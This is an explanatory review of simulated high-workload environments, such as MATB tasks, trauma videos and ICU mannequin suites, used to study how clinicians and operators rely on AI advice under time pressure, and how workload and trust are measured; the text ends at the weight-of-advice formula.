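# Simulated high-workload environments for studying human-AI decision-making under time pressure

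## What are these simulations, and why not study real work instead?

A simulated high-workload environment is an artificial version of demanding work, such as flying an aircraft, running a reactor or treating badly injured patients. Researchers control the tasks, the time available and the advice a person receives. In many recent experiments the advice comes from a real or simulated AI, and the researchers make some of it wrong on purpose and record how people respond.

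Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, built one such environment for 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians. Each participant sits at a computer and starts a video. A voice gives the ambulance crew's report on an injured child, then the examination findings, while a monitor shows the vital signs. Before a countdown ends, the participant must decide whether the child needs each of five life-saving procedures, including a blood transfusion, brain surgery and opening the chest. The voice talks for about a minute and a half, leaving 30 seconds on the countdown. At that point, in half of the cases, a display shows one recommendation about transfusion and another about brain surgery. Participants know that the system can make mistakes but not how often. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without any AI, and made three of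 the twelve that each participant was due to see wrong.

### Telling the terms apart

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity their tasks take up, while task load is the demand of the tasks themselves. The trauma cases put much the same task load on everyone, but a surgeon with 25 years of experience probably spends less effort on the ambulance report than a resident with four. Beyond this, researchers disagree about how to define workload. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* lists several rival definitions and finds none that everyone accepts. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Human Mental Workload* and proposed one more.

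Time pressure is easier to pin down. Staal (2004), in *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a literature review for NASA, reports a formula by Hendy, Farrell and East:

decision time = task load ÷ processing rate

time pressure = decision time ÷ time available

Suppose that when the voice stops, the surgeon still needs 24 seconds of thought. With 30 seconds on the clock, the ratio is 0.8, which is tight but manageable. If a puzzling recommendation adds another 15 seconds, the ratio rises to 1.3, and the surgeon has to skip something, guess or think faster. Advice meant to relieve time pressure can therefore increase it. In the actual experiment, participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions.

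Stress is different from workload and time pressure, although people often use the word for both. Staal adopts McGrath's definition, which combines the perceptions of a demand, of one's ability to cope with it, and of how much coping matters. By that definition, a deadline need not be stressful. A surgeon watching a video knows that no child will die, so the stress is much lower, even though the time limit may be the same as in a hospital. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, link the two more closely, treating stress as a response that time pressure causes, sometimes before the deadline arrives. Under either view, stress has effects of its own. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) cites an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress,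 they still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but they communicated worse and remembered less of the case.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust only loosely predicts what people do. Someone may trust an aid and intend to use it, but not have time to. In the trauma experiment, the recommendations appeared only after the voice had finished. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to receive one, the participant had already answered and moved on to the next patient, so those decisions are not evidence of distrust.

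*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) divided people's behaviour with warning systems into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation, as when the surgeon orders blood because the display recommends it. Reliance means leaving the automation to its work, or not checking, while it stays silent. If the display also had an alarm for low blood pressure, a surgeon who stopped glancing at the monitor because no alarm had sounded would be relying on it. A person can do one without the other, because frequent false alarms are a reason to ignore an alarm when it sounds, and missed emergencies are a reason to keep watching when it does not.

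Delegation goes a step further, in that the surgeon, on their own initiative, has the system watch the blood pressure and turns to the child's airway. The trauma experiment did not offer this option. Neerincx and colleagues describe teams that prepare for delegation with "plays", patterns of coordinated action agreed beforehand, as in a sports playbook.

Much recent research uses "reliance" more broadly, to cover accepting advice as well. "Appropriate reliance" has this broader sense and means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement with the aid is a poor sign of appropriate reliance. A surgeon who accepted all twelve recommendations would be right nine times without exercising any judgement.

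To study a person's judgement, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions into four outcomes. If the surgeon's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer counts as correct self-reliance and changing it counts as over-reliance. If the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, changing it counts as correct reliance on the AI and keeping it counts as incorrect self-reliance.

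### From written cases to full control rooms

Simulations differ in how much of the workplace they rebuild, and more realism usually costs the researchers control, money or participants.

Written cases recreate the least of the real work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians read four to six descriptions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose treatments. One case, picked at random, came without AI advice, so the researchers could also see how the same physicians decided alone. The median decision took 106 seconds. Written cases let researchers give everyone identical facts and reach busy specialists without bringing them to a laboratory, but they leave out nurses' questions, alarms at nearby beds and the patient's body. A countdown restores some of the urgency, though perhaps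 the wrong kind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, acknowledges that real pressure in that job comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a time limit on each.

Simplified computer tasks don't reproduce a whole profession, but they still make people handle several demands at once. The best known is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA test in which a person does several basic cockpit tasks at the same time. The experimenter controls how many tasks arrive and when, and students can take part. This convenience has influenced whom researchers study. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

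Virtual reality puts a person inside a computer-generated workplace, which researchers can rearrange in software. However, the person loses the physical feel of the controls and the patient.

The nuclear industry uses a more formal vocabulary. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes four types of simulator. A basic principles simulator demonstrates a plant's main physical processes. A part-task simulator models a particular plant in detail but leaves some systems out. A full-scope simulator models the plant's systems in detail within an actual control room. An "other-than-full-scope" simulator has different screens and controls from the plant it models.

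*Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (Blackett, 2023) shows how the choice of simulator can limit what a study can test. Researchers at Halden in Norway set up three copies of a free teaching simulator to study whether one operator could run three small reactors. The layout and screens were good enough, but the alarms, which were silent coloured tiles, were not. Even with the researchers' own additions, they could not present several alarms from several reactors at the same time, which is the situation that would overload an operator. The simulator also had no electrical systems, so the researchers could not simulate electrical failures. Because it had no instructor's console, they had to program each malfunction to occur at a fixed time, regardless of what the operator was doing.

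A full-scope simulator removes most of these limits, but it is expensive and needs specialist staff, as well as qualified operators, who are hard to find.

The medical counterpart is a physical suite with a mannequin and actors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse, played by a researcher who gave standardised replies. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed two treatments, fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. They could track where physicians looked and test whether the nurse could change their minds. Yet the physicians had no deadline and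 no other patients to attend to. The surgeon at the computer screen worked under more time pressure, despite the less realistic setting. A simulation can therefore have high fidelity, or closeness to real work, in its setting and low fidelity in its time pressure.

Some teams run mannequin simulations in real workplaces. *IN SITU* describes half-hour simulations of severe trauma and cardiac arrest, sometimes unannounced, inside a working emergency department. The team used real medicines, apart from opioids and blood products, and had to guard against mixing up real and fake ones. They also kept a list of conditions for cancelling a session if the hospital's real work required it.

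### Why real work is a poor laboratory

Researchers should study many questions by watching people work in real hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. But studying what people do with bad advice under pressure this way is difficult for several reasons.

Emergencies are rare. The children's hospital where Mastrianni and colleagues did most of their work is a major trauma centre, yet it treats only about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. Few of those cases would combine a hard decision, a wrong recommendation and a doctor short of time. Reactor accidents are far rarer, and new machines may have no record at all. Blackett notes that researchers had no operating experience with the new small reactors.

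Researchers also cannot ethically give doctors deliberately wrong advice about a real patient. One unsafe recommendation in Festor and colleagues' study was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. Waiting for a real system to make such an error and then observing whether a doctor catches it would be no more ethical. Testing a decision aid on old records avoids the danger but doesn't involve the people who would use it. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that did well on past data but made outcomes worse once hospitals used it.

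In real work, the right decision is often unknown even afterwards. Doctors give some injured patients blood they did not need, and other patients bleed to death before any arrives, so the treatment a child received does not show what the child needed. Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians judge each candidate transfusion case independently and excluded the four on which they disagreed. Sepsis is harder because nobody knows the best dose, so Festor and colleagues asked only whether physicians would stop advice that was plainly extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, though agreement among experts does not prove the labels correct. Simulation makes this problem manageable by letting researchers choose their cases, but does not eliminate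 it.

Finally, no two real events are alike. When two doctors treat two patients differently, the cause may be the patients, the doctors, the advice or the time of night. In the suite, physicians with the same information prescribed widely different doses. That variation could only have come from the physicians. On a real ward, nobody could have separated it from differences between patients.

### Where research simulators came from

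Researchers studied overloaded crews before computers began advising them. Staal describes a 1953 study by Bartlett in which tired aircrew watching instruments let the readings drift further as the hours passed, and focused on the central task while neglecting peripheral things. Automation took over some of that work but introduced new failures. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Other operators made the opposite mistake, such as those in paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse, and much of the later research examines what causes each.

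The turning point in the nuclear industry was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Alarms and warning lights were on, but the operators did not understand that the reactor was losing coolant, and about 40% of its fuel melted. According to *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), training simulators were uncommon before the accident and often did not match the trainee's own control room. Afterwards, the US regulator made them compulsory at every plant and required practice in emergencies.

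Training simulators are awkward to use for research because each copies one plant exactly and researchers cannot easily rearrange it. They are also in heavy use, at about 2,000 hours a year (roughly 40 hours a week) according to a 1992 survey. Halden, which had studied human factors since 1967, therefore built a full-scope simulator purely for research in 1983. Its control room was fully digital, while American plants used a mixture of dials and screens. Idaho National Laboratory began its own reconfigurable simulator in 2010.

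### When the aid is a learned model

The aids in this older research mostly followed written rules. A low-pressure alarm goes off below a set value, and an engineer can predict how it will fail. Early medical aids similarly followed guidelines from the literature and local practice, which a doctor in doubt could look up. A learned model infers patterns from large amounts of data, so there is no rule to look up. Mastrianni and colleagues cite radiologists who struggled to tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones and made poor decisions when the predictions were wrong.

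An AI may also make more errors on the cases where people most need help. The sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* gave good advice overall but worse advice on complex cases. Someone who learns to trust such a model on easy cases may trust it too much on hard ones. Festor and colleagues compare the unsafe recommendations in their study to the hallucinations of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because both come without warning and are presented as confidently as good advice.

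Experimenters get most of their control from scripting the aid, which they cannot do when participants use a language model freely. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Pakkasjärvi and colleagues divided 41 final-year students into teams and gave some of the teams ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. The teams worked through 18 video cases that called for quick decisions, and those with the model could ask it whatever they liked. The model made them neither more accurate nor faster, and they took longer on some complex cases. Little can be concluded about language models in general from so few students and such a weak model. The result is also hard to explain because each team wrote its own questions and so received its own advice, which meant the researchers lost the identical conditions that are a main reason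 for using simulations.

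## How does a simulation create workload and time pressure?

Researchers can estimate how busy a participant will be before running a simulation by dividing the time the tasks require by the time available. This time-pressure ratio applies both to an operator handling a stream of events and to a surgeon facing a single countdown.

Suppose an operator has to deal with four events a minute, and each takes 12 seconds. That makes 48 seconds of work in every 60, a ratio of work to available time of 0.80. If an AI then sends two pieces of advice a minute, and the operator needs 10 seconds to check each one, the work rises to 68 seconds and the ratio to 1.13. Eight seconds of work a minute no longer fit, so the operator has to drop something, fall behind or rush. Accepting the advice unchecked is tempting because it brings the ratio back to 0.80.

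*Operator work load*, a test of three workload measures on a large interactive computer system, found that this ratio and operators' own ratings of time stress were both informative and easy to use. *Combining Time and Intensity Effects*, a study using simulated air traffic control, proposes a model in which the ratio determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform. In this model, a difficult problem is demanding because thinking it through takes up more of the available time.

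The calculation is still crude because it gives an average, and events bunch together. If three of the four events arrive within 15 seconds, the operator has 36 seconds of work to do in 15, a ratio of 2.4, and then a quiet spell. The calculation also assumes that people do one thing at a time, although most of us can listen to a radio message while steering. The time required also varies, since people hurry when they have to. In *Crew Workload Strategies in Advanced Cockpits*, Hart, a NASA psychologist, complained that workload research had ignored how people manage their time and effort to perform acceptably without becoming uncomfortable. A researcher can therefore set the task load but has to measure the resulting workload separately.

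### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The standard tool for setting task load is NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which Comstock and Arnegard (1992) described in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. Its four tasks share one screen, and a script controls what goes wrong and when, so every participant can face the same events at the same times. In the sample script, a fuel pump fails at 22 minutes 30 seconds, a red light comes on 15 seconds later, and a dial drifts one second after that.

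The system monitoring task mostly demands watchfulness. The person monitors two lights and four dials. One light should be on, the other should be off, and the dials' pointers should hover around the middle. When a light or dial departs from this, the person presses a key. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011), the guide to NASA's updated version, gives default limits of 10 seconds for a dial and 15 for a light, after which the fault disappears and the person can no longer respond to it. Researchers score accuracy and speed. In the US Army's version, described in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024), the speed score is the percentage of the time limit left unused, so a four-second response against a 10-second limit earns 60. More frequent faults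 or shorter limits make the task harder.

Tracking never lets up. A target drifts around a window, and the person uses a joystick to hold it in the centre. MATB-II records the root-mean-square deviation, which means squaring each distance from the centre, averaging the squares and taking the square root. One long excursion therefore counts for more than several small wobbles. Researchers can speed up the drift or shrink the target area, and they can also hand the task to an autopilot, which frees the person's hand and much of their attention. (The Army version's tracking formula, as printed, gives higher scores for worse steering. This is presumably a slip, but anyone reusing it should check.)

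In the communications task, participants hear messages through headphones, some for their own call sign and some for other aircraft. They must ignore the messages for other aircraft and respond to their own by setting a named radio to a given frequency, which requires remembering the number while working the controls. The score combines speed and accuracy in setting the radio and frequency, and some researchers subtract points for answering another aircraft's call. MATB-II allows 30 seconds to respond because the spoken instruction can take up the first 10. Researchers increase the workload by sending more messages or adding more calls for other aircraft.

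The resource management task requires planning. The person uses eight pumps to move fuel among six tanks, and must keep the two main tanks near 2,500 units each, with anything from 2,000 to 3,000 acceptable. Each main tank loses 800 units a minute. With the pumps off, a tank that starts at 2,500 falls below the acceptable range in about 37 seconds and empties in just over three minutes. One pump can supply exactly 800 units a minute to the first main tank, but it draws on a small tank that also needs refilling. If that pump fails, the next best supplies 600, so the main tank loses 200 a minute. Starting from the target level, the person then has two and a half minutes to find another route before the tank falls below the range. Researchers score how far the levels stray from the target or how long they stay in range. Faster leaks and more pump failures make the task harder.

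Vogl and colleagues compare six versions of the battery, whose scores are not interchangeable. For example, the Army's fuel target is 2,000 units instead of 2,500. More important for research on AI, only three of the six let the researcher directly set how reliable the automation is, and the Army version defines "reliability" unusually. In monitoring and communications, its automation always gives the right response, but late. With a 10-second limit, it takes 2.5 seconds at 75% reliability and five seconds at 50%. In tracking, it hovers at a set distance from the target. People using this automation must cope with slow or imprecise help, which is a different problem from spotting confident advice that is wrong.

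### Turning up the load

The most direct way to raise workload is to increase the event rate. In a modified MATB, *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used one monitoring fault in the entire underload condition, five a minute for normal load and 15 a minute for overload. At 15 a minute, a new fault appears every four seconds on average, before the operator has dealt with the radio or the fuel. A higher event rate mainly taxes perception and response speed. The underload condition is included because an operator with almost nothing to do also has trouble staying alert.

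Researchers can instead keep each task as it is and change how many run at once. *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (2024) did this with 17 participants in four 10-minute conditions. Extra tasks add work, make people switch between tasks and remember what is waiting, and reduce the time available. If steering takes up a quarter of an operator's attention, the 48 seconds of work in the earlier example have to fit into 45, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.07 with no extra events.

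A deadline cuts the time available for the same work, so people have to trade accuracy for speed or look at less information. But a 30-second limit gives ample time to someone who needs 15 seconds and too little to someone who needs 40. To account for this, Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, first timed each of their 20 participants without a limit, then set deadlines at 100%, 50% and 25% of that person's average. This gave everyone the same time-pressure ratios (time needed divided by time available) of 1, 2 and 4. Few of the experiments on AI advice described so far took this precaution. Mastrianni and colleagues, for instance, gave residents and veteran surgeons the same countdown.

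Interruptions add something that the person did not plan for and may not need to act on. They take up time, and the person has to remember where the original task stopped in order to resume it. *Eye-Tracking Analysis of Attention Disruptions Under Realistic Interruptions During Trauma Management* (Emadi, Mojtahedzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study in which emergency doctors and nurses were interrupted about 11 times an hour. Interruptions were far more frequent in the paper's own virtual-reality scene, which lasted 242 seconds. Fifteen medical interns in Tehran wore headsets showing a 360-degree film of a crowded emergency department, shot with actors from where the doctor in charge would stand. The patient had lost part of a leg in a road accident and had unstable vital signs. Alarms sounded, people talked in the background, students broke in, other patients needed attention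 and the patient's mother was in distress. The interns had to make treatment decisions at four stages while the headset tracked their gaze.

Two emergency specialists had sorted 14 areas of the scene beforehand into relevant ones, such as the patient's face and the monitor, and distractors, such as the mother and a police officer. The interns spent 19.2% of the first 66 seconds looking at distractors, compared with 4.7% of the last 86 seconds. The average ratio of gaze on relevant areas to gaze on distractors rose from 3.4 to 27.6, and Emadi and colleagues conclude that the interns increasingly focused on vital information.

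Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. The share of time spent on relevant areas rose from 52.6% to 60.6%, then fell to 54.0% and ended at 55.5%, while the time spent looking at neither kind of area grew from 26.6% to 38.3%. The ratio rose mostly because its denominator shrank, and it varied widely between interns, with a standard deviation of 26.1 in the last interval. The film was also changing throughout, so people may have looked at the mother less because she was doing less. Nobody watched a version without interruptions, and the researchers ran no significance tests and did not score the interns' decisions. An eye tracker would also not detect the distraction of an intern who kept staring at the monitor while listening to an argument behind them. The study, which involved no AI, shows that researchers can build such a scene and get usable gaze data for 98.6% of it, but it doesn't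 show how the interruptions affected anyone's judgement.

A simulation can make events slower to interpret by degrading information or making people's knowledge unreliable. People then have to search harder and may have to decide without being sure what is going on. The Army's MATB can replace other aircraft's calls with static at a volume the researcher chooses. The silent alarm tiles in Halden's teaching simulator degraded information by accident. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) made knowledge unreliable by teaching 31 participants the normal flow rate of each fuel pump and then warning them that the rates could change, so they had to keep looking at the display instead of relying on memory.

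Smith and colleagues also made failures cause other failures. In the standard MATB, a red light doesn't affect the other tasks. In their version, two of the indicators stood for the main and backup flight computers, and if both failed in succession, the autopilot switched off and the participant had to steer. The autopilot also switched off when radio calls revealed several aircraft nearby, and abnormal power levels shut down pumps. The resulting failure came either 2 to 5 or 12 to 15 seconds after its cause, and the longer delay made people remember the cause while doing other things. Each trial lasted about two minutes and had either nine or 18 initial events, not counting the failures they triggered. Cascades raise the event rate, but unlike unrelated faults, they also give an advantage to people who understand the system and look ahead.

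Finally, researchers can attach rewards or penalties to the task. Smith and colleagues charged participants money for every second that any part of the system was outside its normal state, and on some trials doubled the payment for correctly answering questions about what was happening. In *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback*, Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues (2024) added electric shocks. Worry about such stakes can take up attention that the task needs, but having more to lose may also motivate people to try harder.

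### A deadline is not the same as fear of failure

Adding tasks increases the time required, a deadline reduces the time available, and raising the stakes changes neither, though researchers often describe all of these methods as "pressure". A pilot with an hour to press one easy switch may still be frightened of getting it wrong, while a student doing four tasks at once in the MATB may be overloaded without caring at all.

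In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone get about 55% right on this task, barely better than chance. For each of 24 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then confirmed or changed their own. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. About a third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

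Every participant worked under three payment schemes, with eight reviews in each. In the baseline scheme, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, so someone guessing at random would lose 15 cents a review on average. The third had no penalty, but a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds, and a visible timer ran into negative numbers after that.

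When participants stood to lose money, they took 40% longer over their first answer than in the baseline scheme and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice. The timer sped them up instead, to an average of about 20 seconds a review, compared with about 30 without it. The limit almost exactly matched their normal pace, a ratio of about 1.0, yet they left a third of the time unused. Haduong and Smith attribute this to anxiety and rushing. It also illustrates Hart's point, because people "required" less time once they had a limit.

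Accuracy fell slightly under the time limit, and the type of pressure was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. The effect on how people used the advice is less clear. Haduong and Smith conclude that participants in a hurry relied more on the AI, and one participant admitted doing so. But among participants who saw explanations, the time limit reduced both how often they used correct advice to fix their own mistakes and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. If they had simply followed the AI more, they should have fixed more of their mistakes. They seem instead to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, though even that is uncertain because the type of pressure did not significantly predict either measure. Experiments designed for the question are needed to establish whether deadlines make people follow advice more.

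The design has other limits. The timed scheme mixed a deadline with money, because a late answer forfeited the bonus. A guaranteed wage of $20 an hour limited how much participants could lose. They had no second task, so the experiment compared a deadline with a financial threat but did not test heavy workload. The participants were also amateurs at a task that almost nobody can do, and skilled professionals might react differently to both the deadline and the financial threat.

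### Checking that people felt the load

Researchers usually check workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the person felt), performance, effort and frustration. The person rates each from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with good performance at the low end. They then compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings.

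Take a participant who was mainly short of time:

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,040, and dividing by 15 gives 69. The plain average of the same six ratings is 53, so a reader needs to know which version a study reports. Someone struggling with a sticky joystick might also score 69 because of high effort and frustration ratings, without feeling short of time, so a study of time pressure ought to report the temporal scale separately.

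Another weakness is that people fill in the questionnaire either from memory afterwards or while the simulation is paused. The original MATB pauses for up to a minute, which gives participants a rest during what is supposed to be overload. The Army version instead sounds a tone at regular intervals and gives the person 10 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. This catches changes as they happen but adds another task, and Vogl and colleagues concede that the solution is imperfect.

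Performance scores can be misleading as a measure of workload, even though they seem objective. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) had 72 students do a version of the MATB for eight minutes each at low, moderate and high load, making all four tasks harder at every step. NASA-TLX ratings rose as intended. Accuracy fell in tracking and fuel management, but it improved at each step in communications and between low and moderate load in monitoring. Participants also responded more slowly in both of the tasks where accuracy improved. A researcher who had recorded only communications accuracy would have concluded that higher load improves performance. Even the drop in tracking accuracy is hard to interpret, because it was measured as the share of time inside a target that the researchers made smaller as load increased, so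 someone who steered equally well would have scored worse.

A secondary task can measure workload that doesn't show in performance on the main task. The researcher adds a small, usually intermittent job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and makes the main task harder. If responses to the tone slow down, the person presumably has less spare capacity. But the extra job also adds load, and some people will prioritize it and do worse on the main task. The method works best when participants know which task has priority, which is often unclear in the MATB, where four tasks compete for attention.

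Signals from the body can be recorded continuously without asking the person anything. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also when the screen gets darker. Heart rate responds to effort, but also to fear, movement and caffeine. For this reason, the US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, barred their 17 aviators from caffeine for 16 hours beforehand. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, picks up interference from nearby equipment and the person's muscles. These sensors can also get in the way of the work.

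Combining sensors has limited benefit. Smith and colleagues fitted each participant with six kinds of sensor, covering the brain, eyes, heart, breathing and skin, and tried to predict how well the person understood the situation, which is related to workload but distinct from it. The predictions scored 0.36 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They scored 0.00 for how well participants grasped what events meant, as opposed to noticing them or anticipating what came next.

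Sale and colleagues used an ordinary webcam, which is much cheaper. From movements of the head, eyes and mouth, their software identified which of the three load levels a student was working under 85% of the time if it had been trained on data from that student. For students it had not been trained on, accuracy was 43%, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants had to repeat radio frequencies aloud, and there were more to repeat at high load, so their mouths moved more. Some of the software's success may therefore reflect the task load, which the researchers had set and already knew, rather than mental effort.

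Each measure has different weaknesses, so the safest check is to use several and see whether they agree, though Hanover College's lecture slides *Measuring or Predicting Workload* caution that the measures do not always correlate well. Disagreement can also be informative. For example, if a person's heart races but they report little mental demand, the simulation may have frightened them without creating much workload.

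## How is trust in AI advice measured while someone is working?

Because trust is an attitude, researchers infer it from what people say, how they behave and their physiological signals. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 such measures. The measures differ in how often researchers can take them and how much they disrupt the work, and all are affected by things other than trust.

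### What people say

The most cited trust questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. The person rates 12 statements from 1 to 7, some expressing trust (the system is reliable) and others distrust (the system is deceptive). Like the NASA-TLX, it is too long to fill in during the task, so people answer it in a pause or from memory. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that the checklist is less sensitive than other scales and that people tend to answer it favourably. Trust questionnaires also don't all measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) analysed existing scales and found two separate attitudes that are both called "trust".

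Questionnaires that people answer before the task measure their general propensity to trust machines. This propensity matters most at the start and less as they get to know the particular system.

Researchers usually track trust during the work by repeating one question, such as "How much do you trust the aid?" Homemade scales of this kind, often with a single item, were the most common measure in Kohn and colleagues' review, although few researchers had checked that theirs worked. A quicker version asks only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people watched a simulated robot and could move a trust slider whenever they liked, so the timing of their ratings suggested which events had changed their trust. A slider works less well for someone doing four tasks at once, because if it doesn't move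 for three minutes, their trust may be steady or they may be too busy to move it.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) collected trust ratings much more often. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then completed 40 trials that each paired a picture they had seen with one they hadn't. In each trial, they chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it.

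The ratings also depended on the participant's own answers. Trust in the aid fell more after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a correct one if the participant's first answer had been wrong. A rating taken just after a simulated patient dies may therefore reflect the death as well as the participant's trust in the aid. The method also needs natural pauses and immediate feedback. A reactor operator has few pauses and may not find out for an hour whether the advice was good.

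With repeated ratings, researchers can calculate the area under the trust curve. Suppose two operators rate their trust every five minutes for 20 minutes. One gives 80, 80, 80, 70 and 60, and the other gives 40, 40, 40, 50 and 60. Both would score 60 on a questionnaire given only at the end. The area under the line joining their ratings is 1,500 for the first operator and 900 for the second, or averages of 75 and 45 over the session. The area doesn't show whether trust rose or fell, because a steady climb from 40 to 80 produces the same area as a steady fall from 80 to 40. Some researchers also compare the curve with the aid's reliability, to see whether people trust it as much as it deserves. That assumes a rating of 75 means "right 75% of the time", which most raters have probably never considered.

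### What people do

Behaviour is easier to record. The software logs actions that are already part of the task, so the measurement doesn't disturb the task and produces a data point at every decision. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* points out that it produces no data when there is nothing to decide. A bigger problem is that the same action can have several causes.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
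|---|---|---|
| Acting on a recommendation (compliance) | Trust | The person had already reached the same answer, or had no time to check |
| Leaving the automation alone (reliance) | Trust | The person was too busy to step in |
| Handing over a task (delegation) | Trust | The task was tedious, or the person was overloaded |
| Taking back control (override) | Distrust | The person had time to spare, or the stakes were high |
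| Checking the raw information | Distrust | Checking was quick, or the person was bored |
| Deciding quickly about advice | Trust | There was a deadline |
| Reacting slowly to a fault the automation missed | Trust | The person was looking elsewhere |

A fast response counts as evidence of trust in one row of the table and a slow response does in another, so researchers who report "response time" have to specify which response they timed. Of the other causes, workload is the hardest to deal with because these simulations raise it on purpose, which can change most of the behaviours in the table without changing trust. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend pairing behavioural measures with ratings.

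Averages can also describe behaviour that hardly anyone showed. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students operate a simulated surveillance drone for 100 ten-second trials. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred while searching four photographs for a human figure. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right in 70% of its "danger" calls and 84% of its "safe" calls. Schuler and Yang measured "blind compliance", the share of "danger" alarms that a student acted on without looking at the photographs.

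Blind compliance, which means following an alarm without looking at the photographs, rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students blindly followed either more than 90% of the alarms or fewer than 10%, so the group figure doesn't describe most individual students. Schuler and Yang call the low extreme "disuse", but that term is too strong. A student who used every alarm as a cue to look at the photographs, and then agreed with it, would also have had a blind compliance of zero.

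When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a physician plans to give a drug at a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.20 and settles on 0.16. The physician has moved 0.06 of the 0.10 that separated the two, so the weight is 0.6. Zero means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review of reliance measures prints this formula upside down, which would turn 0.6 into 1.67.)

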